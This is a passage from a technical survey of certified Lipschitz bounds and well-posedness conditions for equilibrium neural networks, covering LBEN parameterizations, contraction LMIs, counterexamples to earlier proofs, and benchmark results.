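The gap also depends strongly on the network's depth and on how its weights were obtained. Kuang and colleagues cite results in which the norm product is loose by factors ranging from about 100 in one earlier study to more than 10²⁰ in Fazlyab and colleagues' experiment on a random 100-layer network. The SDP is therefore most useful for networks that were not trained to keep the norm product small. Pauli and colleagues also use the LMI during training, fixing the multipliers so that the weights can be the unknowns.

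### Bounds for a limited set of inputs

A local Lipschitz bound covers only inputs from a given region and can recover some of the information in the biases. If the region is small, one can compute a range for each v_i. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 if it is active throughout the region and slope 0 if it is inactive throughout. Each neuron then gets its own slope interval [α_i, β_i] in the quadratic constraint.

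For the identity network with x between 0.5 and 1.5, the two neurons have slopes 1 and 0, and the bound falls from 2 to the exact value 1. If the region extends to both sides of zero, both neurons can switch, and the bound is 2 again. Kuang and colleagues note that local bounds in general become uninformative when the region is large.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* adapts the layer-by-layer method to this setting. It has an accurate version that solves small SDPs, a faster version with fewer unknowns, and a third that uses only closed-form formulas and suits certain slope ranges. The same formulas can bound the sensitivity of the part of a network between any two layers, so a user can analyze a large network in pieces.

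## Equilibrium networks with a prescribed Lipschitz bound

A semidefinite program can bound the sensitivity of a trained network, but the bound may be too large to be useful. Revay and colleagues instead choose the Lipschitz bound γ before training and compute the weights from trainable parameters with a formula that guarantees the required matrix inequality for any parameter values. The resulting Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network (LBEN) has exactly one equilibrium for every input and a Lipschitz constant of at most γ.

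### The weighted condition and the Lipschitz condition

For a unique equilibrium, it is enough that some positive diagonal matrix Λ satisfies

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0,

where ≻ 0 again means that all eigenvalues are positive. This is the weighted condition. With Λ = I it reduces to the monDEQ condition. For a Lipschitz bound of γ, some positive diagonal Λ must satisfy the stronger Lipschitz condition

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ) W_oᵀW_o − (1/γ) ΛUUᵀΛ ≻ 0.

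This is the LipSDP LMI in a different form, with feedback allowed in W. This form comes from dividing the LipSDP LMI by γ, renaming Λ/γ as Λ, and eliminating the input block.

The two subtracted terms have no negative eigenvalues, so the Lipschitz condition implies the weighted one. Both terms also shrink to zero as γ grows, so a network that satisfies the weighted condition satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every large enough γ, whatever U and W_o are.

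Both proofs add up the quadratic constraints on the activations with the weights in Λ, which gives ΔzᵀΛ(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0. Suppose first that one input has two equilibria with difference Δz. Then Δv = WΔz, and

0 ≤ 2ΔzᵀΛ(WΔz − Δz) = −Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz.

Under the weighted condition the right-hand side is negative unless Δz = 0, so there is at most one equilibrium.

For two inputs that differ by Δx, Δv = WΔz + UΔx, and the same constraint becomes

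Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz ≤ 2ΔzᵀΛUΔx.

By the Lipschitz condition, the left-hand side is at least (‖W_oΔz‖² + ‖UᵀΛΔz‖²)/γ. The right-hand side is twice the inner product of UᵀΛΔz and Δx, which is at most ‖UᵀΛΔz‖²/γ + γ‖Δx‖². The ‖UᵀΛΔz‖²/γ terms cancel, leaving ‖W_oΔz‖²/γ ≤ γ‖Δx‖². Since Δy = W_oΔz, this means ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖.

Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023) add in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* that if the network is already known to be well-posed, the Lipschitz bound also holds when the matrix in the condition has some zero eigenvalues. This lets the condition reach the smallest possible γ instead of only approaching it.

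### How tight the condition is on small networks

For a single neuron with self-connection w < 1, input weight u and output weight c, the Lipschitz condition is

2λ(1 − w) > (c² + λ²u²)/γ.

Solving for γ gives γ > (c² + λ²u²)/(2λ(1 − w)). The right-hand side is smallest at λ = |c/u|, where it equals

|cu|/(1 − w).

With unit weights, the best certified bound is 2 for w = 0.5 and 0.5 for w = −1. Both equal the exact Lipschitz constant for ReLU, 1/(1 − w). The contraction bound of Jafarpour and colleagues uses μ₊, which is 0 for any negative self-connection, so it gives 1 for w = −1.

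The condition is never worse than the monDEQ bound ‖W_o‖‖U‖/m. Havens and colleagues show this for W_o = I, and taking Λ = (‖W_o‖/‖U‖)I extends it to general W_o. Each of the two subtracted terms is then at most half of the lower bound that the monotonicity constant gives for the remaining terms.

The Lipschitz condition can give a much tighter bound than the product formula when the neurons need unequal weights in Λ. Take W = (0, 4; 0, 0.5) with U = W_o = I. When both ReLU neurons are active, the map from input to state is (I − W)⁻¹ = (1, 8; 0, 2). Its spectral norm, 8.30, is the network's true Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz condition holds for every γ above 8.30, with Λ = diag(1/γ, γ/2). For networks that satisfy only the weighted condition, Havens and colleagues derive the product bound ‖ΛU‖‖W_o‖/m, where m is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of Λ(I − W). On this network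 the product bound is 34 at best, because it takes the worst case separately for the input weights, the feedback and the output weights.

### Existence of the equilibrium

The uniqueness proof does not show that an equilibrium exists. The monotone operator argument proves existence if one replaces the ordinary inner product with the weighted inner product ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΛb and the ordinary norm with ‖a‖_Λ = √(aᵀΛa).

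Write h = Ux + b and F(z) = (I − W)z − h as before. For two states with difference Δz, the weighted inner product of F(z) − F(z′) with Δz is

ΔzᵀΛ(I − W)Δz = ½ Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz,

which the weighted condition makes at least m‖Δz‖_Λ² for some m > 0. So F is strongly monotone in the new inner product. The activation cannot increase distances in the weighted norm, because it acts on each entry separately and Λ only multiplies the square of each entry by a positive number. The convergence proof for forward-backward splitting therefore carries over, with L measured in the weighted norm, and the limit of the iteration is the equilibrium.

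Λ must be diagonal for this argument, because an activation can increase distances in a norm that mixes the neurons. The iteration does not use Λ, so the monDEQ solvers work unchanged. The argument for monDEQs, with each neuron's inequality multiplied by λ_i, also shows that the gradient is well defined.

The 2020 preprint proves existence differently, and that proof has a gap. Revay and colleagues claim that the equilibrium minimizes the strongly convex function

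½zᵀΛ(I − W)z − zᵀΛh + Σ_i λ_i f(z_i),

with f as in the section on monotone networks. As explained there for Λ = I, a quadratic function cannot represent an antisymmetric part, so the claim holds in general only if ΛW is symmetric. A strictly triangular W other than zero never satisfies this, so the proof covers no feedforward network with a connection between hidden neurons. It also fails for the triangular example above. With ReLU, h = (0, 1) and Λ = diag(1, 16), the minimizer is (8, 4), but the equilibrium is (8, 2).

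The preprint's second argument, that a related differential equation always contracts in a fixed norm, also fails. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample.

Later papers rely on the preprint instead of giving a new proof. Manchester and colleagues prove uniqueness and refer to the preprint's contraction argument for existence. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, cite the preprint for the whole well-posedness result, and Havens and colleagues refer to it for detailed proofs. The weighted monotone argument nevertheless proves the theorem, so the guarantees for models built on it still hold.

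### Comparing the conditions for a unique solution

If activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, the weighted condition covers every network that the earlier conditions cover. The monDEQ condition is the special case Λ = I, and a spectral norm below 1 implies the monDEQ condition.

For the absolute-value condition, λ(|W|) < 1, one has to construct Λ. Calafiore and El Ghaoui, who use this condition for neural controllers, note that (I − |W|)⁻¹ equals the sum I + |W| + |W|² + … and so has no negative entries. The two linear systems

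(I − |W|)d = (1, …, 1) and (I − |W|)ᵀe = (1, …, 1)

therefore have solutions with only positive entries. Set λ_i = e_i/d_i, so that Λd = e, and let

M = Λ(I − |W|) + (I − |W|)ᵀΛ.

Every entry of Md is positive, and no off-diagonal entry of M is. The matrix with entries d_i M_ij d_j thus has positive row sums, which means that each diagonal entry is larger than the absolute values of the other entries in its row combined. By the Gershgorin circle theorem, this matrix has only positive eigenvalues, and so does M. Taking absolute values can only increase vᵀΛWv, so for every nonzero v

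vᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)v ≥ |v|ᵀM|v| > 0.

The same construction works if one keeps the signs of the diagonal entries of W, so it also covers the condition μ(W) < 1 of Jafarpour and colleagues.

For W = (0, 4; 0, 0.5), the monDEQ condition fails because 2I − W − Wᵀ = (2, −4; −4, 1) has a negative determinant. With Λ = diag(1, α), the matrix becomes (2, −4; −4, α), which is positive definite exactly when α > 8. The construction gives d = (9, 2) and e = (1, 10), so Λ = diag(1/9, 5), which is equivalent to α = 45. For W = (0, 4; −4, 0), the condition on λ(|W|) fails because λ(|W|) = 4, but Λ = I works because W + Wᵀ = 0. Combining the two networks, with no connections between them, gives a four-neuron network that fails both earlier conditions but satisfies the weighted one.

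The weighted condition is still not necessary. Consider a loop of three ReLU neurons in which neuron 1 excites neuron 2, neuron 2 excites neuron 3 and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 1, each with strength k. Raising z_1 can only raise z_3, and raising z_3 can only lower the value neuron 1 computes. So z_1 must equal a continuous non-increasing function of itself, which has exactly one solution. The network is therefore well-posed for every k, but the weighted condition holds only for k < 2. With Λ = I, this limit follows because the largest value of vᵀWv for a unit vector v is k/2. Unequal weights cannot raise this limit, because the loop has the same form whichever neuron comes first, apart from signs that do not affect the condition. If some Λ worked, its cyclic rearrangements would work too, and so would their average, which is a multiple of I.

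| W | μ(W) < 1, best weights | monDEQ | Weighted condition | Well-posed with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4; 0, 0.5) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 4; −4, 0) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Both networks side by side | no | no | yes | yes |
| Loop of three neurons, k = 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| (0, 2; 2, 0) | no | no | no | no |

The absolute-value condition also works for activations with slopes between −1 and 1, but the weighted condition works only when the slopes are between 0 and 1. For example, w = −2 satisfies the weighted condition, yet the equation z = |−2z + 1| has two solutions, 1/3 and 1.

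With ReLU, the weighted condition allows more matrices than the monDEQ condition, but the network can't represent any new functions. Rescaling each state z_i by √λ_i, as in the section on contraction, leaves the output unchanged and replaces W with Λ^½WΛ^−½, which satisfies the monDEQ condition. In the triangular example with α = 16, this changes the connection from 4 to 1. Activations such as tanh don't allow this rescaling, so with them the weights in Λ can add new functions. For ReLU networks, the main benefit of LBEN is control over γ.

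### Weights that satisfy the conditions automatically

The set of well-posed weight matrices is not convex. For example, the ReLU networks with W = (0, 4; 0, 0) and W = (0, 0; 4, 0) are both feedforward and therefore well-posed, but the average of these matrices, (0, 2; 2, 0), is not. But the weighted condition is linear in Λ and the product ΛW, so an optimizer could impose it as an LMI during training. Revay and colleagues consider enforcing the LMI a major bottleneck even for networks of up to about 100 neurons, and they derive direct parameterizations instead.

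The weighted condition says that the symmetric part of Λ(I − W) has only positive eigenvalues. Every matrix with this property has the form VᵀV + εI + S, where V is an arbitrary square matrix, ε is a small positive number and S is antisymmetric (Sᵀ = −S). Setting Λ(I − W) equal to this expression and solving for W gives

W = I − Ψ(VᵀV + εI + S), with Ψ = Λ⁻¹ = diag(e^d_1, …, e^d_n).

The exponentials keep the diagonal positive for any real numbers d_i, and S = N − Nᵀ, where N can be any matrix. Substituting W gives 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ = 2VᵀV + 2εI, so the condition holds for all V, N and d. When Ψ = I, this is the monDEQ formula with m = ε.

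For the Lipschitz condition, the symmetric part of Λ(I − W) must also outweigh half of each subtracted term. Adding these halves to the formula gives

W = I − Ψ( (1/2γ) W_oᵀW_o + (1/2γ) Ψ⁻¹UUᵀΨ⁻¹ + VᵀV + εI + S ).

Substituting this W into the Lipschitz condition cancels the subtracted terms and again leaves 2VᵀV + 2εI. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore change U, W_o, V, N, d and the biases freely, with no projection or semidefinite program. Conversely, any W that satisfies the Lipschitz condition has this form if ε is small enough.

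The formula meets the bound by adjusting the feedback. For one neuron, it allows only a self-connection w below 1 − |cu|/γ. With input and output weights of 1, w must be negative if γ = 1 and below −1 if γ = 0.5. A stricter bound therefore requires stronger self-inhibition, as do larger input or output weights. Like LipSDP, the condition ignores the biases, so it also excludes some weights for which the network with its actual biases would satisfy the bound.

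### Tests on handwritten digits

Revay and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 80 ReLU neurons on MNIST for 40 epochs. They compared LBENs with the monDEQ and the unconstrained equilibrium network, and used the same search for sensitive pairs of images to see how tight the bounds were. They also measured the test error after an attack had changed each image by a vector of length up to 5 or 10.

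| Network | Largest ratio found | Test error | Error, attack of 5 | Error, attack of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBEN, γ = 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% |
| LBEN, γ = 0.4 | 0.372 | 4.44% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
| LBEN, γ = 0.8 | 0.715 | 2.59% | 17.4% | 80.1% |
| LBEN, γ = 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 85.5% |
| LBEN, γ = 5 | 2.912 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| LBEN, weighted condition only | 9.8 | 2.03% | 56.0% | 82% |
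| monDEQ | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% | 88.6% |
| Unconstrained | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% | 77.9% |

For γ = 1, the true Lipschitz constant lies between 0.865 and 1, so the certified bound is at most 16 percent too high. The bounds of 0.2 and 0.4 are even tighter. At γ = 5, the search reached only 58 percent of the bound, so the bound may be loose or the search may have missed the worst pair of images.

A bound of 1 lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points compared with the unconstrained network and reduced the error under attacks of length 5 from 49 to 19 percent. Stricter bounds lowered accuracy further, with a test error of 7.41 percent at γ = 0.2. The LBEN with γ = 5 had the lowest test error but a higher training error, which Revay and colleagues interpret as a regularizing effect. Its test error was 0.22 percentage points lower than that of the LBEN without a bound, a difference of 22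 of the 10,000 test images, which can easily arise by chance.

The table also shows that the Lipschitz constant is an imperfect guide to accuracy under attack. The unconstrained network had by far the highest observed sensitivity, but attacks of length 5 harmed it less than they harmed the monDEQ. Against attacks of length 10, it did better than every LBEN except those with γ = 0.2 and 0.4. A Lipschitz constant describes the worst pair of inputs anywhere, which may be far from any test image. The attack was also a fast gradient method, which is weaker than attacks that take many steps, so a stronger attack could have raised all of these error rates.

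Prescribing the bound took almost no extra time. An epoch took 14.8 seconds for the LBEN with γ = 5, 14.4 for the monDEQ and 16.1 for the unconstrained network. The method of Pauli and colleagues, which imposes the LMI on feedforward networks during training, made training almost 50 times slower. Pauli and colleagues' network had an error of 3.55 percent and a certified bound of 8.74, both worse than for the LBEN with γ = 5, though the two architectures differ. Revay and colleagues also saw training become unstable in some cases for the unconstrained equilibrium network, but never for an LBEN.

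### Convolutional networks and larger tasks

Revay and colleagues compared a convolutional LBEN with γ = 2 to a convolutional monDEQ on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The LBEN had a higher test error (22.75 percent versus 19.5 percent), but the largest ratio found was 0.8 for the LBEN and 8.3 for the monDEQ. Under attacks of length 10, the LBEN's error was 56 percent and the monDEQ's was 72 percent.

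The search reached only 40 percent of the certified bound. Revay and colleagues suggest that the bound is looser here because they made groups of neurons share a multiplier to simplify the computation.

The convolutional version also could no longer use the fast solver. W now contains the term W_oᵀW_o, which is not a convolution, so the Fourier transform no longer splits the linear system into small blocks. The convolutional version instead used FISTA, an accelerated gradient method for convex minimization that needs no matrix inverse. FISTA's convergence theorem assumes that the equilibrium minimizes a convex function, which again requires ΛW to be symmetric. If the iteration converges, it gives the correct equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence for a general W.

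These experiments show that the parameterization works, but they are too small to establish how much a bound reduces accuracy on harder tasks. The SVHN networks had a single convolutional layer with 40 channels and trained for only five epochs. Their error was about 20 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for Winston and Kolter's multi-tier monDEQ on the same data. Revay and colleagues report one result per setting, with no measure of the variation between training runs.

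Results on CIFAR-10 are less favorable. Gokhale and colleagues list 71.6 percent accuracy for LBEN and 74.0 percent for a small monDEQ. With the strict bound γ = 1, Havens and colleagues reached only 45.1 percent when they trained an LBEN from random weights, while a feedforward network with the same bound reached 65.4 percent. They then converted that feedforward network into an LBEN with the same bound and continued training, which gave 65.5 percent. An LBEN with γ = 1 can therefore represent a much better classifier than the one found by training from random weights. Havens and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting point and to the convolutional structure of the feedforward network, and add that it is not yet well understood how to build a similarly useful structure into an LBEN.

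## Sharper contraction conditions and the cost in expressive power

An LBEN has exactly one equilibrium for every input, but its state does not necessarily approach that equilibrium in an orderly way. Suppose the state moves over time according to

dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + h), with h = Ux + b.

The rest points of this equation are the network's equilibria. The equation is contracting if, in some fixed norm, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at an exponential rate c > 0. Contraction implies a unique equilibrium, and it also applies when inputs change over time, as in recurrent models for control.

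The converse fails because uniqueness concerns only equilibria, where the output of the activations equals the state. While the state is moving, the two differ, and the weighted condition behind the LBEN does not limit that motion.

### Deriving the condition

Gokhale and colleagues derive LMIs that guarantee contraction in the norm defined by a positive definite matrix P. Take two states with difference Δz, and let Δs be the difference between their activation outputs. The squared distance ΔzᵀPΔz changes at the rate 2ΔzᵀP(Δs − Δz), and contraction requires this to be at most −2cΔzᵀPΔz. If the activation slopes lie in [0, 1], then ΔsᵀΛ(WΔz − Δs) ≥ 0 for every positive diagonal Λ. By the S-procedure, it is enough that

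2ΔzᵀP(Δs − Δz) + 2cΔzᵀPΔz + 2ΔsᵀΛ(WΔz − Δs) ≤ 0

for all Δz and Δs, which is the matrix inequality

```
| −2(1−c)P    P + WᵀΛ |
|  P + ΛW       −2Λ   |  ⪯ 0.
```

Λ must be diagonal, but P need not be, so the norm can mix neurons.

Two equilibria for the same input would have Δs = Δz. Substituting this into the inequality leaves 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ⪰ 2cP, which implies the weighted condition. So every network that passes the contraction test also satisfies the weighted condition.

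The other cases follow in the same way. In discrete time, where the layer is applied repeatedly, the goal is that each step shrinks the P-norm of the difference by a factor ρ < 1. For activations with slopes in [−1, 1], such as the absolute value, the available inequality is (WΔz)ᵀΛ(WΔz) ≥ ΔsᵀΛΔs. With semicolons between the rows of blocks, the four conditions are:

| | Slopes in [−1, 1] | Slopes in [0, 1] |
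|---|---|---|
| Discrete time | WᵀΛW ⪯ ρ²P and P ⪯ Λ | (−ρ²P, WᵀΛ; ΛW, P − 2Λ) ⪯ 0 |
| Continuous time | (−2(1−c)P + WᵀΛW, P; P, −Λ) ⪯ 0 | (−2(1−c)P, P + WᵀΛ; P + ΛW, −2Λ) ⪯ 0 |

An SDP solver can check each of these conditions in polynomial time, whereas an exact test for contraction under all slopes would have to check 2ⁿ matrix inequalities. In an extended version of the work, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) call the conditions sharp because no stronger result follows from the S-procedure with these activation inequalities. For symmetric W, the continuous-time condition for slopes in [0, 1] also gives the best possible contraction rate. If the largest eigenvalue α of W lies between 0 and 1, this rate is 1 − α, and the dynamics cannot contract any faster with the activation σ(v) = v.

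### Which weights each condition allows

Gokhale and colleagues prove that if W satisfies a condition for slopes in [−1, 1], it also satisfies the corresponding condition for slopes in [0, 1]. They also prove that each discrete-time condition implies its continuous-time counterpart with rate (1 − ρ²)/2. Replacing Λ with Λ/ρ in the condition for slopes in [0, 1] improves this rate to 1 − ρ.

For slopes in [−1, 1], continuous time gains nothing. Eliminating the lower block of that condition gives

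WᵀΛW ⪯ 2(1−c)P − PΛ⁻¹P ⪯ (1−c)²Λ,

where the last step completes a square. This is the discrete-time condition with ρ = 1 − c and P = Λ. Both conditions therefore require that, after a suitable rescaling of the neurons, W has a spectral norm below 1. The four conditions thus define only three different sets of weights, each contained in the next, and the weighted condition allows a still larger set:

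| W | Slopes in [−1, 1] | Discrete, [0, 1] | Continuous, [0, 1] | Weighted condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.9; 0.9, −0.9) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One neuron, w = −2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 4; −4, 0) | no | no | no | yes |

The matrix in the first row has a spectral norm of 1.8 and fails all the contraction tests from the earlier section. Plain forward iteration nevertheless contracts if the slopes lie in [0, 1]. With Λ = I, ρ² = 0.9 and P = (1.1, −0.9; −0.9, 1.1), the left-hand side of the discrete-time condition becomes

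−0.09(Δz_1 + Δz_2)² − 0.9(Δz_1 − Δz_2 − Δs_1 − Δs_2)²,

which is never positive. This P weights the difference between the neurons far more than their sum, and no diagonal P can do that.

For the neuron with w = −2, forward iteration can alternate forever, but the differential equation contracts at rate 1. In continuous time, the neuron responds to its own inhibition gradually and does not overshoot.

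### A unique equilibrium without contraction

The matrix W = (0, 4; −4, 0), on which plain iteration cycles, satisfies the weighted condition with Λ = I because W + Wᵀ = 0. Gokhale and colleagues show that the differential equation nevertheless contracts in no weighted Euclidean norm. Let P = (p, q; q, r), and let S again be the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. Contraction requires

2P − PSW − WᵀSP ≻ 0

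for every S with entries between 0 and 1. If only the first neuron is active, the determinant of this matrix is 4(pr − q² − 4p²), so r must exceed 4p. If only the second is active, the determinant is 4(pr − q² − 4r²), so p must exceed 4r. No positive p and r satisfy both.

With h = (0, 17), the equilibrium is (4, 1). Only the first neuron is active at the states (5, 1) and (5.1, 1.1). The Euclidean distance between the trajectories starting there initially grows at a rate of 100 percent per unit of time, because an error in the second neuron feeds into the first with strength 4. This growth does not appear in a norm that gives the first neuron little weight, but such a norm magnifies the effect of the first neuron's error on the second when only the second is active.

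With a general strength k in place of 4, the dynamics contract in some weighted Euclidean norm if and only if |k| < 2, while the weighted condition holds for every k. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021) had already given this counterexample for strengths of 2 or more in *RNNs of RNNs*.

No fixed norm works for k = 4. If only the first neuron is active for one unit of time, the difference between two trajectories is multiplied by e⁻¹(1, 4; 0, 1). If only the second is active, the factor is e⁻¹(1, 0; −4, 1). If both matrices shrank every difference in some norm, their product would too, but the product has an eigenvalue of about −1.88.

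A 1992 result cited by Kozachkov and colleagues shows that every trajectory still converges to the equilibrium when the input is constant. They left open whether the weighted condition implies contraction in a norm that changes with the state. It does not for ReLU with time-varying inputs. A periodic input can keep each neuron active in turn for one unit of time along a periodic trajectory, and the distance between that trajectory and some nearby ones then grows by a factor of 1.88 every two units. This is consistent with their theorem that the dynamics contract if the activation slopes change slowly enough.

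### What remains of the LBEN theory

Revay and colleagues stated the opposite in their 2020 preprint, for the related equation

dv/dt = −v + Wσ(v) + h,

whose state is the vector that enters the activations. They claimed that the weighted condition makes this equation contract in a constant norm. Kozachkov and colleagues call the claim a conjecture, and *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) notes that it has been conjectured repeatedly, but the preprint presents it as a proved proposition.

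The counterexample carries over by transposition. Contraction of the v-equation in the norm of P requires 2P − PWS − SWᵀP ≻ 0 for every S. Multiplying by P⁻¹ on both sides gives

2P⁻¹ − WSP⁻¹ − P⁻¹SWᵀ ≻ 0,

which is the requirement for the z-equation with Wᵀ in place of W and P⁻¹ in place of P. The transpose of (0, 4; −4, 0) is the same matrix with the two neurons swapped, so the v-equation contracts in no such norm either.

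The mistake is in the appendix of the preprint. The proof needs the matrix 2Λ − gΛW − ḡWᵀΛ to be positive definite for every frequency ω, where g = 1/(1 + iω) and ḡ is its complex conjugate. Revay and colleagues replace both g and ḡ with their common real part. This drops a term proportional to ΛW − WᵀΛ, which is zero only if ΛW is symmetric. In the counterexample with Λ = I and ω = 1, the full matrix has eigenvalues 6 and −2.

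The existence and uniqueness of the equilibrium, the Lipschitz bound and the direct parameterizations all remain valid, because the weighted monotone operator argument proves them without using contraction. The splitting solvers also still converge. However, the preprint's statement that every such network corresponds to a contracting differential equation, even for time-varying inputs, is false. Its suggestion to find equilibria with cutting-plane methods is also no longer justified, because it relies on the same constant norm.

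### Weights that guarantee contraction

For training, Gokhale and colleagues turn the continuous-time condition for slopes in [0, 1] into a direct parameterization. Eliminating the lower block of the LMI gives

(P + WᵀΛ)Λ⁻¹(P + ΛW) ⪯ 4(1−c)P.

This holds exactly when Λ^−½(P + ΛW) = 2√(1−c) T P^½ for some matrix T with a spectral norm of at most 1. Solving for W gives

W = 2√(1−c) Λ^−½ T P^½ − Λ⁻¹P.

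The unconstrained parameters are two square matrices X and Y and a vector d. They determine T = X(I + XᵀX)^−½, P^½ = YᵀY + εI with a small ε > 0, and Λ = diag(e^−2d_1, …, e^−2d_n). The formula produces every W that satisfies the condition, except those excluded by ε and by the strict bound on the norm of T.

A DEQ needs only the equilibrium, so requiring its dynamics to be contracting is stricter than necessary. Gokhale and colleagues acknowledge that Peaceman-Rachford splitting allows more weight matrices, but point out that its matrix inverse becomes impractical for large graph networks. With N nodes and n neurons per node, computing the inverse takes on the order of (Nn)³ operations and destroys the sparsity of the graph. Forward-backward splitting, however, needs no inverse and converges under the weighted condition. Contraction is therefore more important when the trajectory matters,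 for example in an analog circuit that follows the differential equation.

### Input-dependent weights

With constant weights, a well-posed ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant even if no one prescribes a bound. Its equilibrium is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the input with at most 2ⁿ different slopes. Gokhale and colleagues avoid this restriction by letting the weights depend on the input:

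z = σ(W(x)z + b(x)).

Feedforward networks compute b(x) and the free parameters in the formula for W, so each input has its own contracting dynamics and a unique equilibrium. However, the equilibrium can change much more sharply from one input to the next.

A single neuron with self-connection w(x) = 1 − x is enough to show this. For 0 < x ≤ 1, the equation

z = max(0, (1 − x)z + 1)

has the unique solution z = 1/x, which becomes arbitrarily steep near zero. The layer stays simple, since for a fixed z it depends on x with slope at most |z|. The difficulty moves into the solver, which slows down near zero because the contraction factor 1 − x approaches 1.

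To bound the sensitivity in general, let z and z′ be the equilibria for x and x′, and let W(x) and b(x) have Lipschitz constants ℓ_W and ℓ_b. If 2Λ − ΛW(x) − W(x)ᵀΛ ⪰ 2δI with δ > 0, the activation inequality gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ (‖Λ‖/δ)(ℓ_W ‖z′‖ + ℓ_b) ‖x − x′‖.

The factor ‖z′‖ comes from the change in W, which multiplies the state. The equilibrium can grow with the input, so there may be no single bound for all inputs. If δ and Λ are uniform, Gokhale and colleagues conclude that the map is locally Lipschitz, meaning that every input has a neighborhood with a finite Lipschitz constant. On a bounded set of inputs, such as images with limited pixel values, the same formula gives one finite constant. The architecture does not control the size of this constant, and the published results include neither its value nor a test under adversarial attack.

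They do include accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Parameters | Data augmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBEN | not given | no | 71.6% |
| monDEQ, one convolution | 172,000 | no | 74.0% |
| Input-dependent weights | 134,000 | no | 78.27% |
| monDEQ, one convolution | 854,000 | yes | 82.0% |
| Input-dependent weights | 134,000 | yes | 82.30% |

Without augmentation, the new network is about four percentage points more accurate than the monDEQ and has fewer parameters. With augmentation, it matches a monDEQ more than six times its size, since the difference of 0.3 points equals the reported spread of the monDEQ result. The comparison omits Winston and Kolter's multi-tier monDEQ, which reached 89.0 percent with a million parameters. On MNIST, the new network reaches 99.33 percent and a monDEQ of similar size reaches 99.1 percent.

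A larger set of weight matrices cannot explain the improvement over the LBEN and the monDEQ, even though Gokhale and colleagues present expressivity as a benefit of sharper conditions. For a fixed input, the contraction condition allows fewer matrices than the LBEN's weighted condition, and for ReLU the weighted condition adds no functions to those the monDEQ can represent. The improvement could come from making the weights depend on the input, from the feedforward networks that compute the weights, which may do much of the classification themselves, or from differences in training. To separate these causes, the table would also need results for a model with the same feedforward networks and a constant W, and for a model with input-dependent weights under the monotone parameterization.

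### The argument against a global bound

The goal of a locally Lipschitz map comes from Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*. They argue that a global Lipschitz bound on the equilibrium removes the main advantage of implicit models, the ability to produce a complicated function by repeating a simple layer.

Their theorem concerns general layers f(z, x), which they call regular if two conditions hold:

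- For each state z, f is globally Lipschitz in x, with a constant that grows at most linearly with ‖z‖.
- For each input x, f is a contraction in z with a factor κ(x) < 1 that varies continuously with x.

The factor κ(x) may approach 1 near some inputs. By the theorem, the equilibrium maps of regular layers are exactly the locally Lipschitz functions. The domain can leave out inputs where the function is undefined, so 1/x is allowed for x ≠ 0.

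To show that every equilibrium map is locally Lipschitz, compare the equilibria z and z′ for two inputs. Changing the input moves f(z′, ·) by at most ℓ(z′)‖x − x′‖, where ℓ(z′) is the Lipschitz constant of f in x at the state z′. The contraction then gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ ℓ(z′)‖x − x′‖ / (1 − κ(x)).

The equilibrium map can therefore become arbitrarily steep near a point only if κ approaches 1 or the equilibrium itself grows without bound.

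For the other direction, Liu and colleagues take any locally Lipschitz function F and define

f(z, x) = (1 − ε(x))z + ε(x)F(x), with 0 < ε(x) < 1.

The equilibrium is F(x), and the contraction factor is 1 − ε(x). The function ε is chosen to fall to zero near any point where F becomes too steep, fast enough that both ε and εF are globally Lipschitz. For F(x) = 1/x, ε(x) can be proportional to x, which makes εF constant.

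This construction shows that a suitable layer exists, but not that a small network can represent it or that training will find it. The layer already contains the product ε(x)F(x), and the iteration only divides it by ε(x). An ordinary network with a division at the end could compute the same function without iterating. "Simple" here refers to the layer's Lipschitz constant, not its number of parameters.

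Liu and colleagues tested whether trained models behave this way. They compared the outputs for original and slightly changed inputs after each iteration and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change.

In photograph deblurring, this ratio was 0.14 or 0.44 after one iteration, depending on the design, and rose to about 5, while image quality improved and then stabilized. The better design outperformed an ordinary network with the same denoising architecture by more than 2 decibels on average. For steady fluid flow, the ratio rose from 23 to about 367 over 50 iterations, and the average relative error fell to 7.8 percent. In linear programming, an implicit graph network with 722 parameters had a training error of 0.203, compared with 0.233 for an explicit network with 2,088 parameters. In a pretrained looped language model, prompts that differed by one or two words produced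 increasingly different answers as the number of loops grew.

However, a function with a global bound can also produce a rising ratio. For the neuron z = max(0, 0.99z + b), iteration from zero gives a slope of 1 after one step and 100 in the limit, although the weights are constant. The measured ratios are also finite, so a network with a global bound somewhat above 5 might have done the deblurring equally well. Training did not enforce the regularity conditions, so although the models converged in the tests, the theorem does not guarantee that they have a unique equilibrium for new inputs.

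### When a global bound costs accuracy

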